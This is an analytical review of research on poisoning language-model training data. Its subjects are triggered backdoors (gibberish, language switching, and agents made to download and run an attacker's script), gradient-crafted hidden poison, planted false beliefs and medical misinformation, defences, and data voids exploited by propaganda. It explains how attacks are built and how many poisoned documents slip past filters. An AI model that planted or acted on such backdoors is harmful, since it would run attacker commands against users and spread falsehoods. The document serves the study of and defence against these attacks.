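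Website owners can reduce the problem by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post or moderating comments. Of the pages with comments, 85% use WordPress, so stronger protection there could have a wide effect. These measures burden people who want to comment anonymously and small sites with nobody to moderate comments.

Correctness checks would address the problem most directly, but they are hard to automate. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the criteria their human annotators had used to find defects. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92, while the best model's agreement with the human labels was 0.57. The models were worst at finding broken logic and misused functions, which requires reading the whole document.

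A simpler check flags names missing from a reference list. The researchers built such a list from half of a collection of real code and tested the check on names from the other half. It flagged 61.5% of those real names as fabricated. Such a check can't distinguish an invented name from a real one that isn't on its list, and the founder of a village school probably wouldn't be on it.

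## How few poisoned documents can plant a triggered behaviour?

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In the best-known experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. In a later experiment with a more demanding behaviour, 250 documents had no measurable effect.

Researchers had usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If attacks need a fixed percentage, they become harder as corpora grow. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, even a tenth of a percent is 15 billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of corpus size, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

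### The 250-document experiment

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a given amount of computing. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations, each run three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

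The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a rare trigger string. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They couldn't have done that with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a base model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

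The study had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A value of 100 means the tokens were as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely ones.

The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, regardless of model size. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

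The threshold is probably between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. In graphs that Anthropic published with the study, the two largest models start to write gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. In the 100-document runs, the larger models may have finished training just before the backdoor would have appeared.

Gibberish is probably an easy behaviour to plant. Random text usually has little lasting effect because it appears in unrelated contexts, but here it always follows the same trigger. Each document contains hundreds of these random tokens. Training on each one raises a different token's score, but together they teach the model that almost anything can follow the trigger.

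### Does the number matter, or the share?

The comparison across model sizes changes both the size of the model and the amount of clean text it trains on. A model with 13 billion weights trains on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, which might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example, so the two effects could cancel out.

Gu and colleagues' measurements for rare facts show how. If the frequency needed falls with model size M as M^(−1.152), and the corpus grows in step with the model, then

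documents needed ∝ frequency needed × corpus size ∝ M^(−1.152) × M = M^(−0.152)

A model 22 times larger would need only about 37% fewer poisoned documents. A theory in which the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data can therefore also predict a nearly constant number.

The runs with half and double the usual text are a better test, because they change the amount of clean data without changing the model. For the model with 600 million weights, the gibberish started at roughly the same number of poisoned documents with half, the usual and double the amount of text. If the share of poisoned documents were what mattered, the run with the most text would have needed four times as many as the run with the least. This supports the claim that the number matters, but only over a fourfold range of training text and in two small models.

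Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Starting from a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model halfway through its pretraining, they continued training on mixtures containing 0.1% to 5% poisoned examples. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

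They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which needed fewer poisoned examples. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers. In each case, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch to German on more than 80% of triggered prompts. In a similar test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights learned to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. According to formulas fitted to these results, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about three to five more poisoned examples. Other formulas might fit equally well, so the exact figures don't mean much.

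The number needed isn't a constant of nature, though. When the team lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, it rose from about 20 to 90. It also depends on the behaviour and the model:

- *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times to plant a hidden tool call, an unwanted action by an AI agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000.
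- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can train instead of the whole model. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights and 15 in one with 7 billion.

Poison that harms a model's general performance behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the share of poison rose. If ε is that share, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

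C · ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Here the share matters directly. In a smooth problem, a would be 2, because the poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. A tenth as much poison would then do a hundredth of the damage.

The measured exponents weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. Limiting how strongly such examples affect the learner reduces the poison's influence, but the learner also learns less from the clean ones. A model that learns readily from unusual documents can therefore be easier to poison.

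### Does a rare trigger explain the result?

Many readers agreed with the Hacker News commenter that clean data failed to dilute the poison because the trigger appeared nowhere else, so nothing contradicted what the poisoned documents taught. The hackernoobtips blog post *just 250 malicious documents* went further and described the absence of dilution as an insight from the research itself.

Souly and colleagues instead point to larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples, an idea that heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* repeated.

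The readers' explanation is still plausible, since it follows from frequency matching. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) uses similar reasoning for classifiers and concludes that poisoned examples dominate more easily where clean data is sparse. But frequency matching can't be the full explanation, because it implies that a single document would be enough, and 100 documents failed.

Clean text can weaken a backdoor even if it never contains the trigger, because training on it changes weights that the backdoor also depends on. In the German-switching experiment, the attack's success rate fell slowly during continued training on clean text. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning Llama, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. The claim that clean data causes no dilution is therefore too strong.

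Slow forgetting may explain both the decay and the nearly constant number. At the rate Chang and colleagues measured in a model with 7 billion weights, doubling the gap between poisoned documents would reduce the gain from each one by only about 7.5%, and quadrupling it would reduce the gain by 15%. Adding more clean text would then raise the number of poisoned documents needed, but by too little to notice in these experiments. This is a guess, because Chang and colleagues measured the forgetting of invented facts rather than backdoors.

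A rare trigger also helps an attacker because fewer people will set off the backdoor by accident. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, a 2026 paper on models that classify molecules, proves a simple version of this for a model that behaves normally except when the trigger is present. The model's extra error on clean data can't exceed the share of clean examples that contain the trigger and don't belong in the attacker's chosen category. This explains why a backdoor with a rare trigger is hard to notice, but not why so few documents are enough to plant it.

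A direct test would keep the poisoned documents the same and add the trigger, followed by normal text, to different numbers of clean documents. If the readers are right, the attack should need more poisoned documents as the trigger becomes more common in clean ones. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text, but not how often the trigger appeared in it.

### From a pretrained model to an agent

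Most people never use a base model, so a backdoor matters mainly if it survives post-training. Souly and colleagues say they didn't test this under realistic conditions, but in a simplified test they fine-tuned their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the backdoor had come from fine-tuning, about 100 such examples brought it below 30%.

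That test may understate how persistent the backdoor is, since the new examples directly discouraged answers in German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples to counter it. Earlier results on persistence were mixed. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors planted after pretraining could survive safety training, especially in larger models. Yiming Zhang and colleagues found the same year that some backdoors planted during pretraining survived and others mostly didn't.

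In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning, all with clean data, to turn the models into agents that run commands in a computer's terminal. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from an address the attacker controls, so the attacker could change the script even after the agent was in use.

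The experiments tested two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, for example on a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could already be on that company's computers, so an attacker wouldn't have to put anything there.

For each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger, the researchers sampled 32 attempts. They reported both the share of prompts on which at least one attempt contained the planted command and the share of all attempts that did. After the last stage of post-training, the averages over three runs were:

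| Weights | Company path, at least one of 32 | Company path, single attempt | Rare string, at least one of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure is the rate at which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, it did so about half the time. Counting 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that meets the same trigger many times, since the attacker needs only one success.

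With the rare string, some prompts must have been much more likely than others to set off the backdoor. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded on about 44% of prompts, but the observed figure was 10.5%.

The control tests suggest that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without it never produced the command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without a trigger. They also did about as well as the clean agents on ordinary tasks, so a developer who tested only performance would not have noticed the poisoning.

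Post-training seems to have exposed the backdoor rather than removed it. Before post-training, the models had not learned the format of the prompts, and success rates were mostly low. With the company path, the largest model's rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining and varied widely between runs. It rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning, and was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

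#### Statements worked better than examples

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the planted command. Others were ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change, stating that the command goes with the trigger. The results above come from the prose documents. For the company path, the 4-billion-weight model's success rate was 92.7% with prose documents and 3.2% with sample conversations. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

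The researchers suggest that sample conversations teach a habit of responding, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite. Prose instead gives the model a belief about what should follow the trigger, and clean conversations don't correct it. That belief resembles the false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted with synthetic documents, though here the poisoned documents were a small part of an otherwise normal pretraining corpus.

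The comparison isn't perfectly even. The sample conversations came in 20 styles, compared with 50 for the prose documents. They also used many chat formats, but never the one the finished agents used, because the researchers assumed an attacker wouldn't know it. An attacker who did know that format might get better results with conversations, but prose doesn't require that knowledge and gives filters less to detect.

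#### Which trigger is really rarer?

The rare string worked much less well than the company path, which suggests that rarity isn't all that matters in a trigger. But the test doesn't isolate rarity, because the two triggers also appeared in different kinds of task. The rare string appeared in tasks unrelated to downloading a script, usually inside an attached message or log. The company path appeared in setup requests, where an agent would naturally download and run a script.

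Inserting the rare string directly into the task made little difference. The largest model's success rate was then 12.5%, but the tasks were still unrelated to setup. A fair comparison would use both triggers in the same requests.

The company path may also be rare in the training text, since a file path that looks ordinary on a company's own computers could be almost absent from web pages. If so, little other training text contained either trigger, and the difference in results came mainly from the requests. The model had learned a general pattern for the path rather than a list of specific paths, since paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents worked just as well as those that did.

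### Why did 250 documents fail here?

At a rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. They also tried far smaller numbers, with one run per setting. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all post-training. A dash marks a combination they didn't report.

| Weights and training tokens | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
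|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion | Rare string | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion | Company path | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion | Rare string | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion | Company path | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 billion, 100 billion | Rare string | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion, 100 billion | Company path | 0% | – | – |

These results need not conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, because the documents in the agent experiment were much shorter. They averaged about 200 tokens (at a rate of 0.01%, 50,000 documents made up about 10 million tokens), compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. This means 2,500 of the short documents contain roughly as many tokens (500,000) as 250 of the long ones (420,000). The runs with 250 short documents contained only about 50,000 poisoned tokens, less than a third of the amount in the 100-document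 runs that failed to produce gibberish.

It isn't clear whether it is better to count poisoned documents or poisoned tokens. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who can get one page into a corpus can always make the page longer. But the German-switching results suggest that the number of separate training updates matters, and one long page would produce fewer updates than many short pages.

The behaviours differ even more than the lengths. A model has to abandon its usual predictions to produce gibberish, but in the agent experiment it has to reproduce a particular command, in a conversation format that the poison never used, after further training that never rewarded the command. It makes sense that the agent experiment takes more poison.

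Neither the number of poisoned documents, nor their share of the corpus, nor model size fully explains the results of the smaller runs. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 1.7-billion-weight model reached a success rate of 20.8%, while the largest model reached only 0.8%. The 1.7-billion-weight model averaged 4.0% in the main experiment, which used about ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus. In the main experiment, the largest model's success rate with the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three seeds, so a single run can easily be misleading.

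Hu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor survived in the largest model with only 2,500 poisoned documents. The 1.4% success rate means that the command appeared on 14 of 1,000 prompts, in about 22 of 32,000 attempts. The model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is too weak to give a good estimate of how many documents a reliable attack would need.

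### Poison that never contains the planted behaviour

In all these experiments, a defender who knew the trigger could have found the poisoned documents by searching for it. This would not have worked in *Winter Soldier*, where Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, both made of random tokens, without including either sequence in the training data.

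The method uses gradients. Training on the secret itself would move the weights in a certain direction. The researchers used an existing model to search for other texts that would together move them in nearly the same direction. They tried to make this quantity as close to 1 as possible:

cos(gradient from the secret, combined gradient from the poisoned texts)

The cosine is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Training on texts with a high cosine should have much the same effect as training on the secret.

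The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its 20 most likely predictions. For the largest model, the chance that a model not trained on the poison would do as well was about 1 in 10^55.

That figure shows that the poison had an effect. A random token has only a 0.04% chance of being among the top 20, so even partial success is strong evidence. But the figure doesn't show that the model would reliably give the secret response, because a token that ranks twentieth will rarely appear in an answer.

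Bouaziz and colleagues mainly present the method as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone trained a model on their data. It works like a copyright trap that the developer can't find by searching for the secret. It is less practical for an individual author, because it requires a suitable model, a guess at how the developer splits text into tokens, and a lot of computing power.

The number of poisoned tokens again seemed to matter more than their share of the training text. In a model with 360 million weights, with about the same amount of poison in 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens of training text, the researchers found 25%, 25% and 20% of the secret tokens among the top 20. They describe this as a "critical mass" of around 120,000 tokens. The amount of training text again varied fourfold.

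Bouaziz and colleagues made the secret prompt from random tokens so that it wouldn't interfere with the training data. This fits the readers' explanation of the 250-document result, but the researchers didn't compare the prompt with a more common one. Further training on a billion tokens of clean text from the same sources left the effect unchanged, though the researchers left post-training to future work.

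The poisoned texts were easy to spot because they were barely readable, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. The researchers also repeated the texts in the training data, so deduplication would probably have removed many of the copies. They did not try to disguise the texts, and readable ones might be harder to find.

### Defences during training

Developers can filter out poisoned documents before training, but filters miss plenty of fluent text that contains false or harmful claims. Hu and colleagues say that filters would need to catch almost all the poison because so little is needed. In the gibberish experiment, though, removing 60% of the 250 documents would have left 100, which failed at every model size. An attacker who expects a filter to remove 90% can still publish 2,500 documents and have 250 left.

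Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to commit to their documents first, and developers can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Documents that plant a command also share searchable details. Hu and colleagues' documents varied in subject and style, but all had to include the same web address. Developers might find such documents by counting how often unfamiliar addresses appear next to instructions to run a script, though the documentation for new software could look much the same.

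If the poison gets through, developers can try to find or remove the backdoor in the trained model. Souly and colleagues describe five approaches from earlier work:

- Inspecting inputs for anomalies such as very improbable tokens. This could catch a rare string, but it also flags harmless oddities and would miss an ordinary file path.
- Reconstructing possible triggers, either by generating them or by looking for suspicious activity inside the model.
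- Altering inputs, for example by rewording them, so that the trigger no longer works. This fails if the trigger is part of the meaning and survives the change.
- Retraining the model on clean examples or removing suspicious parts of it. Retraining can be ineffective in large models.
- Training a classifier to recognise differences between clean and poisoned models.

In *SilentCall*, the clean examples taught the model when not to use the hidden tool call. If poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour was no longer well hidden, and a defender could detect it without knowing the trigger. In fine-tuning, an attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the behaviour but few enough to keep it hidden. This upper limit hardly matters in pretraining, because clean text far outnumbers poisoned text.

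### Defences in use

Developers can also check an agent's actions, since it can do harm only if something lets it act. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to the rest of the computer, and giving them only the permissions they need. A separate program can block commands that aren't on an approved list, screen commands for danger, or ask a person to confirm risky ones.

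These measures don't require knowing the trigger. They are especially useful against the company path, because an agent can't do its job if a filter removes every path that contains the company's name. Hu and colleagues didn't test how well the measures work, and each has a drawback. An agent that asks permission for every download is less useful, and people who see many harmless requests may approve a bad one without reading it.

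Action checks give much less protection when the harm is in the text itself. A sandbox won't stop a chatbot from writing gibberish or recommending the wrong medicine. It also might not catch a coding agent that adds a subtle flaw to a program, because the user asked it to write code. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command, and they leave open whether an attacker could plant a behaviour as flexible as fitting a flaw to each program.

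### How far do the results extend?

The largest model in the gibberish experiment had 13 billion weights and the largest agent had 4 billion, both far smaller than leading commercial models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the nearly constant number of poisoned documents will hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Hu and colleagues expect larger agents to be at least as vulnerable, because attacks succeeded more often on larger agents in their main experiment, but three sizes are a weak basis for predictions about a model hundreds of times larger.

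The amount of training text per weight may matter as much as model size. Souly and colleagues tested between 10 and 40 tokens per weight in pretraining. Developers often train small models on far more, about 1,900 tokens per weight in Morris and colleagues' example. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant across model sizes partly because larger models learn faster, a small model trained on that much text could need considerably more than 250. But the increase might be modest if forgetting is as slow as Chang and colleagues' measurements suggest.

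The order of training could also change the result. Many developers now end pretraining with a stage that gives more weight to high-quality text. Poison in this stage would have less time to fade, while poison that appears only earlier would be followed by a long stretch of clean training. Hu and colleagues didn't include such a stage, so their agents don't show which effect would be stronger.

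## Can planted text change what a model says without a trigger?

A planted claim without a trigger can affect anyone who asks about its subject, but it competes with everything else the model has learned about that subject. If the argument about rare documents is right, it should face the least competition on subjects few people have written about. Researchers have shown that planted training text can change ordinary answers, even on well-known subjects, but they have barely tested whether answers about obscure subjects are easier to change. The evidence is better for chatbots that search the web, where one page on an obscure subject can be enough to change the answer.

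### False beliefs planted in pretraining

Slocum and colleagues gave false beliefs to a model after its post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted such beliefs during pretraining. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots using clean example answers and preference training.

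The poison covered 50 comparisons between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The researchers generated 50 questions for each comparison, used 40 in the poison and kept 10 for testing. The poisoned documents were short conversations in which an assistant always favoured the same option in a given comparison. This was the wrong answer for facts, while for products the researchers picked it at random so that a general preference for famous brands couldn't explain the results.

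To test a model, they compared the probabilities of two responses to a question it hadn't seen. The attack succeeded if

p(response favouring the planted option) > p(response favouring the other option)

After post-training was complete, the poisoned models favoured the planted option in more comparisons than clean models did, for both products and facts. In one sample answer, the largest model stated that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both states.

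This measure is coarse. A rise in a false answer's share of the two probabilities from 49% to 51% counts as a success, but a rise from 1% to 40% doesn't, even though users would notice the second change far more.

The beliefs may have survived post-training because nothing in it corrected them. The clean examples were general conversations, which probably contained very little about printers or the area of Texas. Scott Alexander expects companies to use post-training to decide how models answer questions on touchy subjects such as religion, but they are unlikely to do the same for printers.

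The poisoned text totaled 100 million tokens. If the researchers divided it evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus, which is at the low end of what Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a belief. Each comparison had only 40 questions, so a million tokens must include many near-copies. The researchers didn't test how many would survive deduplication.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could control 0.1% of the training data through Wikipedia alone. Carlini and colleagues estimate that timed edits could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the data for the original OLMo models. Zhang and colleagues multiply these figures to get up to 0.27% of the corpus, though nobody is likely to make so many edits. Changing a single comparison might take only a hundredth as much text, but the experiment didn't test this.

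The team's other three attacks used triggers. Two, which made a model write gibberish or repeat its private instructions, survived post-training. The third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gibberish attack worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. They didn't try reducing the amount for false beliefs, so the gibberish result doesn't show how little text it takes to plant one.

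### Medical misinformation

Alber, Oermann and colleagues (2025) tested false medical claims, a more dangerous kind, in a *Nature Medicine* study. They used a language model to write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. They then added articles from this set to the Pile, an open training dataset that includes medical research, and examined the answers of models trained on the altered dataset.

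In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica news report, puts the share of harmful answers at over 7%. With ten times as much misinformation, the share was over 10%, so most of the extra articles had little effect.

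A clean model also gives some harmful answers, so the poison didn't cause all of the 7%. If the 4.8% increase is relative, the clean model's rate was already about 6.7%, and the poison added only a third of a percentage point. If the increase is in percentage points, the poison caused most of the harmful answers.

The 60 medical topics the team considered were common, averaging more than 200,000 mentions each in the dataset, according to Kowatek. If vaccines were mentioned about that often, the 2,000 false articles would be about 1% of the text on the subject. Frequency matching would then predict a small effect rather than none, which fits the results reasonably well. Most mentions of vaccines don't address the particular claims in the false articles, so these articles were probably a larger share of the text about those claims. The poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical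 topics that the attack hadn't targeted.

#### Would a bigger corpus need more articles?

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They did not test this. Llama 2 was trained on 20 times as many tokens as the model they attacked, and they estimated that it would take 20 times as many articles, which assumes that the attack depends on the poison's share of the corpus.

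Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a triggered behaviour stayed nearly constant as the corpus grew. If that also held for vaccine misinformation, 2,000 articles would be enough for a corpus of any size. If the articles instead had to make up a constant share of the corpus, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need about 300,000. The larger estimate seems more likely to me, because a bigger corpus contains more true text about vaccines but may not contain more text with an attacker's invented trigger.

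For an obscure subject, the answer could be closer to the constant number, because a corpus ten times larger may contain hardly any more pages about a village school if few such pages exist.

#### Why the standard tests missed it

The poisoned models passed several standard tests of medical performance. NYU Langone, the hospital where Oermann works, describes this as unexpected, but it makes sense because most such tests consist of multiple-choice exam questions. A model can choose the right option and still write something harmful when a patient asks an open question.

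An attack on one topic also has little effect on the total score of an exam that covers all of medicine. If 2% of the questions were about vaccines and the poison changed 5% of the answers to those questions from right to wrong, the total score would fall by 0.1 percentage points, which no developer would notice.

The team's proposed defence checks a model's answers, so nobody has to find the poisoned articles in its training data. It compares the answers with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it detected 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. But it can only check relationships that someone has recorded, so it would be more useful for common treatments than for diseases that few doctors have written about.

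### Are obscure subjects easier to change?

Researchers working on image generators had already suggested that subjects with fewer training images are easier to poison. *Nightshade* (2023) points out that these models train on millions or billions of images, but often only thousands are associated with any one concept, which it calls "concept sparsity". In its simplest attack, 500 to 1,000 mislabelled images were enough to corrupt what a model drew for a concept such as "dog".

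*Nightshade* shows that even a familiar concept, such as dogs, can make up only a small share of the training data, so an attacker competes with thousands of images instead of billions.

Similarly, millions of pages mention Texas, but far fewer compare its area with California's. A false comparison competes mainly with pages that compare the two states' areas or give both figures. The number of documents about a subject may therefore matter less than the number that bear on the exact claim. This could explain how Zhang and colleagues changed answers about such famous places.

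#### A result that goes the other way

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) report differences between kinds of facts that are the opposite of what the argument predicts. In *Layer of Truth*, they continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on text about 52 facts, written in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and academic prose. Some of the text stated the true answer to a question, and the rest stated one plausible false answer, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

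The researchers varied the false share of the text and sorted the models' answers into true, false and neither:

| Share of training text with the false answer | Answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% |

Typically, 25–35% of the answers matched neither option. If we exclude these answers, using 30% as a rough average, false answers made up about 10% of the rest in the first row, 43% in the second and 80–90% in the third. These shares are quite close to frequency matching, except when all the text was false.

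To compare the facts with each other, the team used the difference

log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

which is negative when a model prefers the false answer. Common, concrete facts moved further towards the false answer than specialised or time-specific ones did. The hockey question was repeatedly among those that moved furthest.

This is weak evidence against the argument, because the experiment removed the redundancy that is supposed to protect common facts. The training text covered only the 52 facts and included no more true pages for common facts than for specialised ones.

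The false answers also weren't equally easy to learn. "Ball" is a common word that already appears in many sentences about sport, including some about hockey, whereas little existing text would make a model likely to give the wrong atomic number for gold. A fair comparison would need false answers that started with similar probabilities.

The result shows that a model's existing knowledge of a common fact does not make it immune to further training. Churina and colleagues found that a model's preference often stayed the same for a long time and then switched quickly. When the training text was entirely false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 updates.

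Standard tests again gave mixed results. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, mostly stayed the same, while scores on a test of everyday common sense fell sharply. A developer who relied on TruthfulQA would have missed the false beliefs.

#### The missing experiment

None of these studies held the amount of poison constant while varying the number of true documents about the same fact. Researchers could do this using document counts like those of Kandpal and colleagues. They might choose facts of one type, such as who founded a school, that have 10, 1,000 or 100,000 supporting documents, and insert 250 false documents about each. They could then compare the results with the shares that frequency matching predicts.

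If 250 documents were too few for the model to learn a claim, it might output a founder's name for the obscure school that is neither the true one nor the planted one.

Slocum and colleagues found that planted false claims about recent events held up better than ones that contradicted basic physics, which gives the argument some indirect support. But the claims also differed in plausibility, so the difference may not be due to coverage.

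### Data voids and the Pravda network

Before chatbots became popular, people had noticed that neglected subjects were easy to exploit. In a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society, Golebiewski and boyd described data voids, subjects on which a search engine can find little reliable information. Search engines still return something, so a few poor pages can dominate the results. A chatbot that searches the web has the same problem, but it turns those pages into a single fluent answer.

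In 2025, data voids became part of a dispute about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a Moscow-based group of websites that republish and translate pro-Kremlin material. It has few human readers (one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder), so several researchers suspected that the network was really aimed at AI systems.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that a Moscow-based network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, debunked them in about 48%, and gave no clear verdict in 18% (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

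Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result that April. They entered 13 prompts into four chatbots, using four instances of each in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Material | 15 false stories from the network | 13 prompts: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on very specific claims |
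| Answers repeating false claims | 33% | 5% |
| Main explanation | Deliberate infiltration | Data voids |

Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of chatbots and questions. Alyukov and colleagues left out six of the systems that NewsGuard tested, and three of their prompts were about claims that major news outlets had already debunked. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all its prompts, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. Because of these differences, we can't treat 33% and 5% as estimates of the same thing.

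#### Which answers cited the network?

Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 chatbot answers (8%). Of these, 20 came from their own very specific prompts and 14 from NewsGuard's. None came from the three prompts on widely debunked claims, though we would expect about eight at the average rate. They conclude that chatbots cited Pravda sites where better sources were missing.

The citation rate varied widely between products. Almost all the citations came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers, so it must have cited the network in nearly a third of them. Most of the answers that cited the network warned that the claims were unverified or disputed, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports.

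Citing the Pravda network and repeating its claims were mostly separate problems. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 false answers must have had another basis. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, though most citations of the network came from another chatbot. Gemini's errors might have come from its weights, other websites or accepting what the prompt assumed. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out invented answers.

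#### Manipulation or missing information?

Manipulation and data voids are compatible explanations for the Pravda links. Someone who plants text should expect the most success in a data void, where it has the least competition. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful manipulation would have made the links appear across all kinds of prompts. But the pattern they found is what we should expect from the argument about rare documents, whether or not the network intended it.

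Their better argument is that the network's choice of material makes a deliberate strategy of filling data voids less likely. The network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, including stories that Western media have covered thoroughly, whereas an organisation trying to exploit data voids would presumably concentrate on neglected subjects. However, a network that publishes enough text will fill some voids by accident.

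NewsGuard later moved closer to their view. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propaganda exploits gaps in online information, so both sides now accept that these gaps matter.

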